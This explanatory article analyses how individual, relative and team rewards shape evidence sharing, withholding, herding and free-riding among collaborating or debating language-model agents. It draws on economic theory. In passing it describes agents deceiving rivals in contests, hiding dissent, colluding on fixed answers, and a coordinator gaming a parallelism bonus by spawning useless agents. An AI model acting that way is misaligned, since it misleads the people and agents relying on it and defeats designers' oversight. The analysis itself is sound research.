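# Individual versus team rewards for information sharing among debating or collaborating AI agents

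## What does it mean to reward AI agents individually or as a team?

In a multi-agent system, several AI agents work on the same task. Each agent is typically a large language model with its own instructions and information, and the agents exchange messages in ordinary language before they answer. Often no agent has all the relevant evidence, so the result depends on what they tell each other. What they tell each other may depend on whether the designer scores each agent on its own answer, scores each against the others, or scores them all on the group's result.

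In 1982, the economist Bengt Holmström analysed this question for teams whose members choose how hard to work when nobody can observe any one member's effort. If a member bears the full burden of an effort but receives only a share of what it produces, they may not make it, even when the team as a whole would gain.

Language-model agents face this problem in several arrangements. They may pool evidence for a single answer. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) gives the example of a team diagnosing a computer failure, where one agent reads the network logs, another the hardware sensors and another the software errors. *TeamGym* (2026) similarly splits the key facts of a legal, financial, medical or software case among the agents. Agents may also debate before a judge, a format that AI safety researchers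 have proposed for supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. In an experiment in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026), one model argued for the truth about a claim and another argued against it, in front of three jurors. One agent may also check another's work, for example by reading a program that the other wrote and reporting the bugs before anyone runs it.

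### Five reward rules

Suppose three agents answer a question whose correct answer is B. Agents 1 and 2 answer B, agent 3 answers A, and the group adopts the majority's answer. Let $r_i$ be 1 if agent $i$'s answer is right and 0 otherwise, and let $G$ be 1 if the group's answer is right and 0 otherwise. The table shows the rewards under each rule. The last row is a half-and-half mix of individual and team reward.

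| Rule | Formula | Agents 1 and 2 (right) | Agent 3 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accuracy reward | $R_i = r_i$ | 1 | 0 |
| Relative reward | $R_i = r_i - \bar r_{-i}$ | ½ | −1 |
| Team reward | $R_i = G$ | 1 | 1 |
| Contribution reward | $R_i = G - G_{-i}$ | ½ | 0 |
| Agreement reward | $R_i = m_i$ | ½ | 0 |
| Mix with $\tau = ½$ | $R_i = (1-\tau)\,r_i + \tau G$ | 1 | ½ |

In these formulas, $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average of the other agents' own scores, $G_{-i}$ is the group's expected result without agent $i$'s answer (a tie counts as ½), $m_i$ is the share of the other agents whose answers match agent $i$'s, and $\tau$ is the weight on the team.

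People use "individual reward" for both the separate accuracy reward and the relative reward, but the two affect sharing differently. Suppose agent 1 has a document that would persuade agent 3 to switch to B. Under a separate accuracy reward, agent 1 still receives 1 if it sends the document. Under a relative reward, sending it reduces agent 1's reward from ½ to 0 because all three agents are now right. An exam marked against a fixed key uses a separate accuracy reward, while an exam graded on a curve uses a relative one, as does a debate that gives the winner +1 and the loser −1. A finding about "individual incentives" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which reward the experimenter used.

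The team reward gives agent 3 full reward for a wrong answer because the other two agents made the team succeed. This is an example of the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) points out that when every agent learns from the same team score, the randomness of its teammates increasingly obscures its own effect as the team grows.

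A contribution reward tries to recover that effect by subtraction. Deshmukh and colleagues build on a version that David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer published in 2001. It takes the team reward and subtracts the average team reward that would have followed if the agent had redrawn its action while everyone else acted as before. The subtracted term does not depend on the action the agent took, so the best action for the team is still the best for the agent, but the reward is less noisy. The same idea works for single messages. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) values a message by how much it raises the probability of the correct option, given what each listener has been told so far. A message that raises that probability from ¼ to ½ for each of two teammates is worth one bit per teammate, or two bits in total, while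 a message that repeats a fact everyone already has is worth nothing.

The agreement reward doesn't require an answer key, so a designer can use it for questions that nobody can grade yet. For the same reason, it gives the full reward to three matching wrong answers.

Mixtures of individual and team rewards are common. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 with a team of five characters. Its designers called the weight $\tau$ "team spirit". At 0 each character kept its own reward, and at 1 the five shared all rewards equally. The designers also subtracted the opponents' average reward, so each side's reward was relative to the other's even when teammates shared everything. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how researchers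 train teams of language models, reports that the larger systems mostly blend several rewards and that designers set all the weights by hand.

### Paying for a stated probability

The usual reward for training models to reason depends only on whether the answer is right, so it ignores confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes that a lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. A proper scoring rule fixes this by rewarding the agent for a stated probability, with the highest reward on average when the agent states its true belief. The standard example, the Brier score, gives a penalty of $(q-o)^2$, where $q$ is the stated probability of being right and $o$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

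Suppose an agent believes its answer has a 70% chance of being right. If it states 0.7, its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Claiming certainty raises the expected loss to 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, and hedging at 0.5 raises it to 0.25. For a belief $p$ and a stated probability $q$, the expected loss is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$, so any gap between statement and belief increases it.

Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier penalty from the right-or-wrong reward. An agent that honestly states its probability $p$ of being right then expects a reward of $p^2$, so it still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty has no upper limit, and using it instead can make a deliberately wrong answer the better choice. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right earns an average of about −0.31, while an answer that is certainly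 wrong, stated at probability zero, earns 0.

Even a well-chosen scoring rule only rewards an agent for reporting its belief honestly, not for sharing the underlying evidence with others.

### A payoff in the prompt and a reward in training

A person in an experiment works for money, but "reward" for a language model can mean two different arrangements, which the literature does not always distinguish.

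A prompted payoff is text in the model's instructions, such as a statement that a correct answer earns a point or that all agents will split a bonus. No payoff is actually delivered, and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, don't change. The text can affect behaviour only through the way the model already responds to such text. A training reward is a number that a program computes after the model has acted. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and after each batch of attempts an update changes the weights to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. The model doesn't need to be told the reward rule for this to work.

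A reward that shapes behaviour in training may have no effect when it is merely stated in a prompt. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) offered 23 models money for correct answers on tasks such as adding numbers and transcribing distorted text, and found no detectable effect on accuracy. But those tasks mostly test ability. Sending a message is a choice, so a stated payoff could have more effect on it.

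Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned Holmström's problem into such a choice. An agent can keep a local reward of 0.35, or give it up and pay a cost $k$ to uncover a hazard hidden in another agent's case, which lets the team succeed. The prompt sets the share $\alpha$ of the team's success that goes to this agent. With two agents and Malenfant's other values, uncovering the hazard beats keeping the local reward by

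$$\alpha - 0.35 - k.$$

If $k$ is 0.10, a share of one half makes the effort worthwhile and a share of 0.40 does not, although the team gains the same amount either way. The model GPT-5.6 Sol switched almost exactly at the boundary given by the formula. Fable 5 understood the payoffs well enough to rank them correctly when asked, but it still uncovered hazards in nearly every case where it lost by doing so.

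Zaman and colleagues found that models responded little to sentences that only restated or emphasised a goal, and much more to a penalty built into the game's scoring. Neither changed the models' weights, but the penalty could change which action scored best. In a game from *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), some prompts instead told the models to prioritise collective welfare while the payoff formula stayed the same. Results from such prompts show how models follow an instruction, so they should be read cautiously as evidence about team rewards.

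Training has the opposite weakness, because it strengthens any behaviour that raises the reward, including behaviour nobody described or wanted. In one case Zhang lists, a coordinating model earns a bonus for parallel work and starts extra agents that do nothing useful.

### When every agent is a copy of one model

Many systems use the same model for every agent, which changes what an "individual" reward can mean. In the training method of Chen and colleagues, one model plays all the agents, and all their rewards update a single set of weights. The agents have separate interests only during a conversation, because by the next round they all share whatever any one of them learnt. A relative reward still has an effect, since the updates favour the moves that won over those that lost, but it trains the model to be a better opponent for itself.

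Copies also tend to make the same choice from the same input. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services with room for eight jobs in total. They wasted more of that capacity when all nine received the same random number than when each received a different one. Agreement among five copies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five independent advisers. This matters for majority votes and even more for rewards for agreement.

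A model may also behave differently when told it is playing against itself. Long and Teplica told models, falsely in most of their games, that the opponent was the same model. This raised or lowered the models' contributions to a common pot, depending on the goal in the prompt. The shifts mostly shrank when they reworded the prompts and stopped asking the models for reasons.

### How sharing goes wrong

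Withholding means not sharing evidence that would help another agent, or sharing it late, regardless of motive. In the game in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), sending a fact to a teammate has no downside for the sender. An agent that refuses or stalls is still withholding, even though it gains nothing by it.

An agent can also keep its disagreement to itself. In hidden dissent, it states the majority's answer publicly but gives a different one when asked in private. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) test for this by asking the agent the same question in an isolated query, assuring it that nobody will see the reply, and comparing that reply with its public statement. They also call this withholding, although the agent is withholding an opinion and the group may already have the evidence. They do not claim that the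 private reply is what the model believes. *Silent Dissent* (2026) instead examines the model's internal activity and finds traces of the agent's original premise as it states the majority's answer.

An agent herds when it adopts other agents' answers instead of using its own evidence, so the group loses that evidence. An agent that changes its answer because a teammate presented a decisive fact is not herding.

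Free-riding means contributing little because the reward depends mostly on the others. In Long and Teplica's game, two players receive 10 points each and put some into a pot, which grows by a factor of 1.6 before they split it evenly. If A puts in 8 and B puts in 2, each gets 8 back, so A ends with 10 points and B with 16.

Collusion means that agents coordinate to raise their rewards in ways that work against what the designer wants. For example, two agents rewarded for agreeing could settle on answering "A" to every question. Zhang uses the word more loosely, for a checker and a model from the same family that drift together during training until the checker's verdict carries no information. This can happen without any coordination.

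### The hidden profile

To study these failures, researchers need tasks whose outcome depends on whether agents share information. The social psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced one in 1985, called the hidden profile. In this task, the facts that every group member starts with favour a wrong option, and the group can identify the right one only by pooling the facts that members hold privately.

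Li and colleagues give four agents an evacuation to plan. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels stand ready with supplies, that a tunnel leads to East Town, which has shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy and a mudslide across its walking trails. North Hill looks worst. But each agent also holds one fact of its own:

- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
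- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire blocks the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. North Hill, which also has a driveway, is the right answer. No private fact is enough on its own to rule out an option, and nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

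A group may wrongly pick West City because its agents withheld facts, herded on the shared facts, or reasoned badly, and the final answer doesn't show which. Giving one agent all eleven facts tests the reasoning separately. Li and colleagues kept a machine-generated task only if agents solved it at least 80% of the time with every fact, and at most 20% of the time with partial facts and no discussion. To tell withholding from herding, researchers need the agents' messages and, preferably, private answers collected during the discussion.

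### The hypothesis

Individual rewards seem likely to make agents withhold private evidence, because that evidence gives each of them an advantage over the others. Under team rewards, agents seem likely to herd or collude, because going along takes little effort and no agent answers for its own mistakes.

Individual rewards give an agent a reason to hide evidence if they depend on outperforming the others. An agent rewarded separately for its own accuracy has no reason to hide evidence, but also no reason to make an effort to share it. A team reward based on agreement encourages agents to match each other whatever the facts, while one based on the truth rewards a lone dissenter who turns out to be right. Language models may also withhold evidence or follow the majority under any of these rewards because of habits from earlier training, in which case a new payoff in the prompt would change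 little.

The hypothesis still predicts that, with the task and instructions held fixed, agents will share less under individual rewards and herd more under team rewards. It would count against the hypothesis if agents withheld information just as often under team rewards, or if agents rewarded only for their own accuracy herded as much as those rewarded as a team.

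## Which rewards give an agent a reason to share or to withhold what it knows?

An example with two agents and one question illustrates most of the incentives. Suppose the answer is A or B, each equally likely before either agent sees any evidence. Agent 1's evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time and agent 2's 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Before they answer, agent 1 can send its evidence to agent 2, with no penalty for sending it.

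If agent 1 sends it, agent 2 does best to follow it even when its own evidence points to a different answer. Both then give the same answer and are right 70% of the time. If agent 1 stays silent, agent 2 is still right 60% of the time. The table shows agent 1's expected reward under three schemes. The contest, a form of relative reward, gives 1 to the more accurate agent and splits the prize in a tie.

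| Agent 1's reward | If it withholds | If it shares |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accuracy reward | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Contest | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Team reward (average accuracy) | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Agent 1 wins when it is right and agent 2 is wrong, which happens 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of the time. They tie 54% of the time, and a tie counts as half a win, so agent 1's expected reward is 0.28 + 0.27 = 0.55. Sharing turns every question into a tie, which lowers that reward to 0.5.

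More generally, if agent 1's evidence is right with probability $p$ and agent 2's with a lower probability $q$, withholding earns agent 1

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p-q}{2}$$

in the contest, while sharing earns it ½. Sharing also raises the pair's average accuracy by $(p-q)/2$, so agent 1 loses in the contest exactly what the team would gain. The more useful its evidence is to agent 2, the more it costs to send.

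A contest can also reward lying. If agent 2 believed every message, agent 1 could send false evidence for the opposite answer. Agent 2 would then be wrong whenever agent 1 was right, and agent 1 would win 70% of the time. If agent 2 understood the contest, it would ignore the message, and the results for both would be those in the withholding column. Agent 2 could still trust evidence it can check itself, such as a document, but agent 1 has no reason to send that either.

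Under the separate accuracy reward, agent 1 gains and loses nothing by sharing, so even a small influence can determine whether it shares. A penalty of 0.01 for a longer output is enough to keep it silent, and a habit of helpfulness from earlier training is enough to make it share. Adding a team reward with weight $\tau$ gives agent 1 a gain of $0.05\tau$ from sharing, so if sending the message carries a penalty of 0.02, it shares only when $\tau$ is above 0.4.

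Repetition can also break the tie. Suppose the agents answer many questions together and each is equally likely to hold the stronger evidence. Each is right 70% of the time if they always exchange evidence, but averages 65% if they never do. An agent with a separate accuracy reward can therefore gain from sharing as long as the other does, provided they keep meeting and each can notice when the other withholds evidence. In the contest, both average 0.50 whether or not they exchange evidence.

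The reward also affects whether agent 1 benefits from hearing from agent 2. Agent 2's weaker evidence never changes agent 1's best answer, so it has no value under a right-or-wrong reward. But it changes how sure agent 1 should be, to 78% when the two agree and 61% when they disagree. Under the scoring-rule reward described by Damani and colleagues, an honest agent's expected reward is the square of its stated probability. Hearing agent 2 then raises agent 1's expected reward from 0.490 to about 0.497, which gives it a small reason to ask for evidence.

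### Why common interests favour honest pooling

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the economic theory of teams. Radner (2018) describes a team as decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. The theory covers who should know what and who should decide what. Groves (1973) points out in *Incentives in Teams* that the theory has no incentive problem to solve, because the members have no conflict of interest.

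When each agent's reward is the team's reward, the combination of plans with the highest expected team reward is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its plan alone. A plan here is a rule for what to send and what to answer for each piece of evidence. No agent can gain by changing its own plan because the expected team reward is already as high as it can be. In the example, the best combination has agent 1 sending its evidence and agent 2 following it.

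*Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation* (McLennan, 1998) applied this reasoning to voting. The Condorcet jury theorem gives conditions under which a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter. Its older proofs assumed that everyone votes for the option their own evidence favours. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) had shown that voting this way can be irrational even when everyone wants the same outcome.

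In one example, three agents each hold evidence that is right 60% of the time, and the group adopts B only if all three vote for it. An agent's vote matters only when the other two have both voted B. If they voted on their evidence, their two pieces of evidence for B outweigh a single piece for A. An agent that wants the team to be right should therefore vote B even when its own evidence favors A, and that vote conceals what it knows.

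McLennan answers that if voting on one's own evidence gives the group a good result, some equilibrium does at least as well, since the best plan is always an equilibrium. If a third agent whose evidence is right 60% of the time joins the original pair and all three vote on their evidence, the majority is right 69.6% of the time, slightly less than agent 1 alone. In a better equilibrium, agent 2 always votes A and agent 3 always votes B. This leaves the decision to agent 1 and brings the group back to 70%, though the votes would look absurd to someone reading the transcript. Agents that can send the evidence itself don't need to do this, because each can weigh all of it.

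Common interests do not guarantee that the agents find the best equilibrium. If agent 2 ignores all messages, agent 1 loses nothing by sending noise, which in turn makes agent 2 right to ignore them. They stay at 65% even though both receive the full team reward. Neither can improve the result by changing its behavior alone, unless agent 2 can verify the evidence once it looks. A team reward removes the motive to withhold, but the agents still need a shared practice of sending and reading evidence.

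Groves asked how to create common interests where they don't exist. He considered an organisation whose head uses reports from unit managers to make a decision that affects several units. If each manager cares only about their own unit, they may gain by lying to the head. Agents that share a resource can have the same incentive. Suppose a coordinator has one slot of computing time, worth 3 to agent 1 and 5 to agent 2, and gives it to whichever agent reports the higher value. If agent 1 cares only about its own score, it would report 6. The indifference in the table therefore holds only when the message can't affect the sender's own chances.

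Groves's solution adds a payment that makes each manager's total reward rise and fall with the whole organisation's result. Agent 1 would then receive 5 if agent 2 got the slot and 3 if agent 1 got it, so agent 1 would report honestly. The head can run the scheme without knowing the true values. Simple profit-sharing also gives managers a common goal, but Groves notes that it doesn't distinguish those who performed well from those who performed badly.

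### What contests do to reports

With two agents and two possible answers, a contest affects what agent 1 sends but not what it answers, because being right is still the best way to win. Larger contests over numerical forecasts also distort the answers. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, 2013) analysed a prize for the forecast closest to the outcome, where each forecaster has both shared and private information.

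An honest forecast leans on the shared information, so it lands near everyone else's. Even if it turns out to be close, many rivals are close too. A forecaster who exaggerates its private information will usually be further from the outcome, but when it is close, it has fewer rivals nearby. If the shared information is worth $m$ observations and the private information $n$, an honest forecaster gives the private part a weight of

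$$w_{\text{honest}} = \frac{n}{m+n}.$$

For $n$ up to 1, Lichtendahl and colleagues found that the weight in a very large contest rises to

$$w_{\text{contest}} = \frac{\sqrt{n^2+4nm(m+1)}-n}{2m}.$$

When agents have three shared observations and one private one, an honest report gives the private observation a weight of ¼. In the contest, each agent gives it a weight of 1 and so ignores the three shared observations.

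Competition makes each forecast less accurate but their average more accurate. In this case, it raises an individual's error from 1.25 to 2.00, while the error of a large crowd's average falls from about 1.19 to 1.00. Error here is the average squared distance from the outcome, in units of the variance of one observation. When forecasters are honest, each one includes the same shared observations, so the average counts them repeatedly, and the exaggeration that comes with competition cancels this repetition. A relative reward can thus bring private information into the final reports, even though it discourages agents from sharing that information with one another beforehand. A designer benefits only by averaging the reports, because any single agent's forecast has the larger error.

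A team reward can produce the same exaggeration for a different reason. In *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, Peker (2022) compared the two rewards by asking people to predict how many heads a biased coin would show in 100 flips. Each person saw 10 sample flips shared with everyone and 10 private ones, so an honest estimate weighted the two sets equally. In some groups, Peker paid people for the accuracy of an average that combined their own forecast with other forecasts based only on the shared flips.

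Suppose the shared flips suggest 30 heads and one agent's private flips suggest 60. That agent's honest estimate is 45. If the nine other agents forecast 30, it would have to forecast 180 to bring the average to 45, so its best permitted answer is 100. An agent that cares only about the team's accuracy should therefore state a number it doesn't believe.

People moved in that direction, though not nearly as far. In the first experiment, each of the 321 participants was in a crowd whose other members were computer programs. Rewarding participants for the crowd's accuracy instead of their own shifted their forecasts towards their private evidence by 4.5 points in crowds of five, 6.5 in crowds of ten and 3.8 in crowds of thirty. When Peker replaced the programs with people, the shift in crowds of ten was 3.4 points. A ten-person contest produced no average shift. Contestants departed from the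 honest estimate more often, but almost as often in the wrong direction as in the right one, perhaps because ties are rare in small groups and there is little need to stand out.

These results suggest that a team reward doesn't always encourage agents to repeat the common view. But they depend on favourable conditions, since each crowd had one informed person, who knew how the others formed their forecasts and how the average worked. Several informed agents might overcorrect unless they coordinated.

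### When a contest should keep progress secret

Agents also decide whether to tell each other how their work is going. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) studies contests to find an innovation that may be impossible. The organiser needs one success and chooses how to divide the prize and whether to announce successes as they happen.

The following numbers fit their two-round example. Two agents may each try twice. The problem has a 50% chance of being solvable, and if it is, each try succeeds half the time. Each try costs 10.2, and the prize is 100. The table shows the expected prize from a second try for an agent whose first try failed. It assumes that both agents tried in the first round, that the organiser has announced no success, and that the rival will try again unless it has already succeeded.

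| Prize | Successes announced | Successes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All to the first success | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| Split among all who succeed | 7.5 | 10.4 |

A second try is worth its cost only in the contest that hides results and splits the prize. When the organiser announces successes, an agent that hears of none after the first round knows that its rival failed too. The chance that a solution exists falls to 20%, so a second try would be worth only 10 even if the rival had stopped, and both give up. When results are hidden, an agent that failed doesn't know whether its rival also failed, so it has more reason to think a solution exists. But if the first success takes the whole prize, a second try earns nothing when the rival has already succeeded. If the prize is split, a rival's success means that a solution certainly exists and half the prize is still available. Both agents then try twice,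 which raises the chance of finding a solution from 37.5% to about 47%.

Halac and colleagues extended this to $N$ agents working in continuous time. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which an agent succeeds if the problem is solvable, $w$ the prize and $c$ the cost of effort. Among contests that never pay a later success more than an earlier one, it is best to announce success and give the winner the whole prize if $\lambda w/2 < c$. It is best to hide success and split the prize equally if $\lambda w/N > c$. In between, it is best to announce success once a certain number of agents have succeeded.

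The secrecy could fail if successful agents told their rivals. An agent that has succeeded wants the others to stop so that it can keep a larger share of the prize. Telling them reduces the prize they can expect, but it also proves that the problem is solvable. When $\lambda w/N$ is at least $c$, the second effect outweighs the first and rivals work harder, so the successful agent prefers to stay quiet. If proving its success meant handing over the solution, the agent would never reveal that it had succeeded.

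Unusually, withholding helps the organiser here. The information withheld is mainly the discouraging news that others have failed. The result also depends on real doubt about whether the problem can be solved. If everyone knew that it could, the ordinary public race would be best. The result doesn't apply to the hidden profile, where the group needs facts from several agents and withholding leaves the answer incomplete.

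### Free-riding when the agents split the gain

So far agent 1 already had its evidence, but an agent must often work to find evidence, and splitting the gain can discourage that work. Suppose four agents share a gain of 10 equally, and one of them can produce that gain by searching for evidence, which takes work equivalent to a loss of 4 for that agent. The search would leave the group better off by 6, but the searcher's share is only 2.5, a net loss of 1.5, so it doesn't search.

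Let $V$ be the gain from a search, split equally among $n$ agents, and let $c$ be what the searching agent gives up to do it. The search benefits the group when $V > c$, but it benefits the agent only when $V/n > c$. If $V = 10$ and $c$ is between 3.33 and 5, an agent in a group of two would search because its share is 5, but an agent in a group of three would not because its share is 3.33.

If only one agent can find anything, the designer could give that agent a larger share. This stops working when every agent can make its own discovery. If each of the four agents could find a different fact worth 10 but lost 4 by searching for it, each would need at least 40% of the total gain, and the shares would add up to 160%.

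Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that this difficulty is general when effort is hidden. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on the result, explains why a cleverer formula for dividing the output doesn't help:

1. At the best level of effort, an agent that slacks off enough to reduce output by a small amount, say 1, saves itself about 1 in effort.
2. To deter it, the payment rule must take away at least 1 when output falls by 1.
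3. Since nobody can see who slacked, the rule must take at least 1 from every agent. With four agents, total pay must fall by 4.
4. If the agents always divide the whole output among themselves, total pay can fall only by 1.

The contradiction comes from the last step, which requires payments to add up to the output. Dropping that requirement allows efficient effort. In the case with four facts, the total gain is 40 and the total cost is 16. The designer could promise each agent 5 if the gain reaches 40 and nothing otherwise. Each agent would then search if it expected the others to, because it would net 1 instead of zero. If it expected another agent to fail, it would have no reason to search, so there is a second equilibrium in which no agent searches.

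Even when the scheme succeeds, some money is left over, and someone outside the team has to keep it. Holmström saw this as a reason for firms to have owners who are partly separate from the workers. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, added that the scheme doesn't generally work for people who dislike risk. This limit matters less for trained agents, because reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward.

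### Giving every agent the whole reward

Nobody has to fund a training reward, so each of the four agents can receive the full 10 when one of them finds the evidence. The rewards then total 40, although the group gained only 10. Searching now leaves the searcher with 10 − 4 = 6 rather than zero. Nine years before Holmström's article, Groves noted in a footnote that if compensation is only an indicator of success, its total needn't match any fixed fraction of the organisation's payoff.

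This is why the team reward $R_i = G$ avoids the free-riding that comes from splitting the reward. Free-riding returns if a prompt promises each agent only a share of the team's success, as Malenfant's did, or if a designer divides the team score by the number of agents but leaves a penalty at full size. With four agents, a fixed penalty for long messages then counts four times as much relative to the score.

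Penalties on messages can still discourage useful sharing when every agent receives the full team reward. In the two-agent example, agent 1's message was worth 0.05 to the team, so a length penalty of 0.06 would stop agent 1 from sending it, whether or not the extra text burdened anyone by that much. The designer has to set the penalty close to the actual burden of producing and reading the message, which is hard to measure.

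Another problem arises when any of the four agents could find the same evidence and a second search would add nothing. An agent that searches receives 6. One that stays idle receives 10 if somebody else searches. If the agents can't agree on who should do it, as may happen with copies of one model under identical instructions, each might search at random. Let $x$ be the probability that an agent stays idle. The two choices are equally good when

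$$10\,(1-x^3) = 6,$$

which gives $x \approx 0.74$. All four then stay idle 29% of the time. For two agents the figure is 16%, so adding agents makes it more likely that nobody looks.

Changing the team reward wouldn't improve this result, because 0.74 is also the probability that gives the group the greatest net benefit as long as all four agents choose independently and in the same way. The remedy is to give the agents different jobs, for example by assigning one document to each.

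The last difficulty is noise. Suppose a training process compares questions on which agent 1 shared its evidence with questions on which it didn't, using only the pair's average accuracy. If sharing raises that average by 0.05, each group needs about 500 questions before the difference is twice its standard error. With ten agents, and evidence that still helps only one listener, the difference shrinks to 0.01 and each group needs about 2,000. With fewer questions, training may reward an agent for silence because its teammates happened to do well, which is one way it can produce "lazy" agents. A separate accuracy reward gives a cleaner signal about agent 1's own answer, but no amount of training on it would show whether agent 1 should share.

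Comparing agents with each other removes some of the noise, because a question they all fail was probably hard. Holmström concluded that competition among agents is useful only for the information it provides, and that "Competition per se is worthless." But subtracting a teammate's score on the same question from an agent's own creates a relative reward, which gives the agent an incentive to withhold what it knows. A designer can avoid this by comparing the team's score with its scores on other attempts at the same question. This also adjusts for difficulty, and agent 1 loses nothing by helping agent 2.

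## Do individual or shared rewards produce herding?

Agents can herd even when no reward favours conformity and each one wants only to be right. Economists described this in two independent papers in 1992. Abhijit Banerjee called it herding, while Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch called it an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. A cascade begins when an agent does best to follow the agents before it, regardless of its own evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a review of later research, treats the two terms as essentially synonymous.

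Suppose several agents answer an A-or-B question in turn. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and each sees the earlier answers but not the signals behind them. Each agent is rewarded only for the accuracy of its own answer.

1. Agent 1 has only its own signal, so it answers with that.
2. Agent 2 can infer agent 1's signal from the answer. If its own signal matches, it gives the same answer. If not, the two signals cancel out and it tosses a coin.
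3. Suppose both have answered A and agent 3's signal is B. Answer A still has a 57% chance of being right, so agent 3 answers A, as it would have done with an A signal.
4. Agent 4 therefore learns nothing from agent 3's answer. It faces the same choice as agent 3 did and also answers A, as does every agent after it.

If the first two answers differ, they cancel out and agent 3 is in agent 1's position. For a signal that is right with probability $p$, the chances after two answers are

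$$\text{right cascade: } \frac{p(1+p)}{2}, \qquad \text{wrong cascade: } \frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2}, \qquad \text{no cascade: } p(1-p).$$

When each agent's private signal is right with probability $p = 0.7$, the first two agents start a correct cascade with probability 0.595, a wrong one with probability 0.195, and neither with probability 0.21. Groups without a cascade repeat the process with the next two agents, so almost every group eventually enters one, and the share that enters a wrong one is 0.195/0.79, or about a quarter. Adding more agents doesn't reduce that share. By contrast, a majority vote of nine agents who each answer from their own signal is right about 90% of the time.

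Each agent still gains from following the others. An agent late in the sequence is right 75% of the time, compared with 70% if it used only its own signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that an agent's payoff doesn't depend on what later agents do, so it has no reason to make its answer informative for them. Rewarding each agent for its own accuracy is therefore enough to produce herding.

The cascade also depends on agents seeing only each other's answers. An "A" looks the same whether it came from a signal, a coin toss or imitation. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if agents could see all the earlier signals, a long enough run of contrary signals would reverse the group's choice. Agents that share their evidence as well as their conclusions can therefore escape a wrong cascade.

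### What an agent would do for the group

Agent 2 could help later agents without lowering its own accuracy. When its signal disagrees with agent 1's answer, both options are equally likely to be correct, so it can answer with its own signal instead of tossing a coin and still be right 70% of the time overall. Later agents could then infer its signal from its answer. If every agent broke ties this way, the share of groups that settle on the wrong answer would fall from 25% to about 16%. A reward for its own accuracy alone gives agent 2 no reason to prefer its signal to the coin toss, but even a small weight on the team's result gives it one.

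Agent 3 faces a harder choice if the first two agents revealed A signals and its own signal is B, because A then has a 70% chance of being right. Answering B would inform the others but lower agent 3's own expected accuracy from 70% to 30%. The table compares three ways for nine agents to behave.

| Behaviour | Average agent is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Each maximises its own accuracy, tossing a coin in ties | 73.8% | 75.3% |
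| The first four answer from their own signals and the rest follow the balance of evidence | 77.6% | 83.7% |
| All nine answer from their own signals | 70.0% | 90.1% |

Under the plan in the middle row, average accuracy is higher than when each agent acts in its own interest, because the last five agents gain more than the early ones lose. A team reward based on average accuracy therefore favours early agents revealing their signals and later agents following the evidence, while one based on the majority's answer favours all nine revealing their signals.

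The 2012 blog post *information cascades revisited*, from The Noisy Channel, suggests rewarding every agent only for the accuracy of the last answer. Each agent before the last should then answer from its own signal, and the last should go with the majority of all the signals. With nine agents, the final answer is right 90% of the time.

But a team reward doesn't guarantee this behaviour. In *Altruistic Observational Learning*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2016) report a result by Nageeb Ali and Navin Kartik that the ordinary cascade remains an equilibrium even when agents want each other to be right. For example, if later agents would dismiss agent 3's dissent as a mistake, dissenting makes agent 3 less likely to be right and informs nobody. March and Ziegelmeyer show that if there are enough agents and they care enough about each other, there are also equilibria in which cascades start later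 and are wrong less often.

### Experiments that changed the reward

Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, tested the effect of the reward directly. Participants received private signals about which of two states a random draw had selected, then announced their answers publicly in random order. The experiment compared three payment rules:

- Under individual pay, each person earned money if their own answer was right. Cascades formed, as they had in an earlier experiment by Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt.
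- Under majority-rule pay, everyone earned money if most of the announced answers were right. Cascades became much rarer.
- Under conformity pay, people earned more for matching the majority than for being right. Cascades were again substantial.

People given majority-rule pay, which is a team reward, herded less than those paid separately for their own accuracy. This is evidence against the hypothesis that team rewards cause herding. Conformity pay did produce herding, but it mainly rewards agreement.

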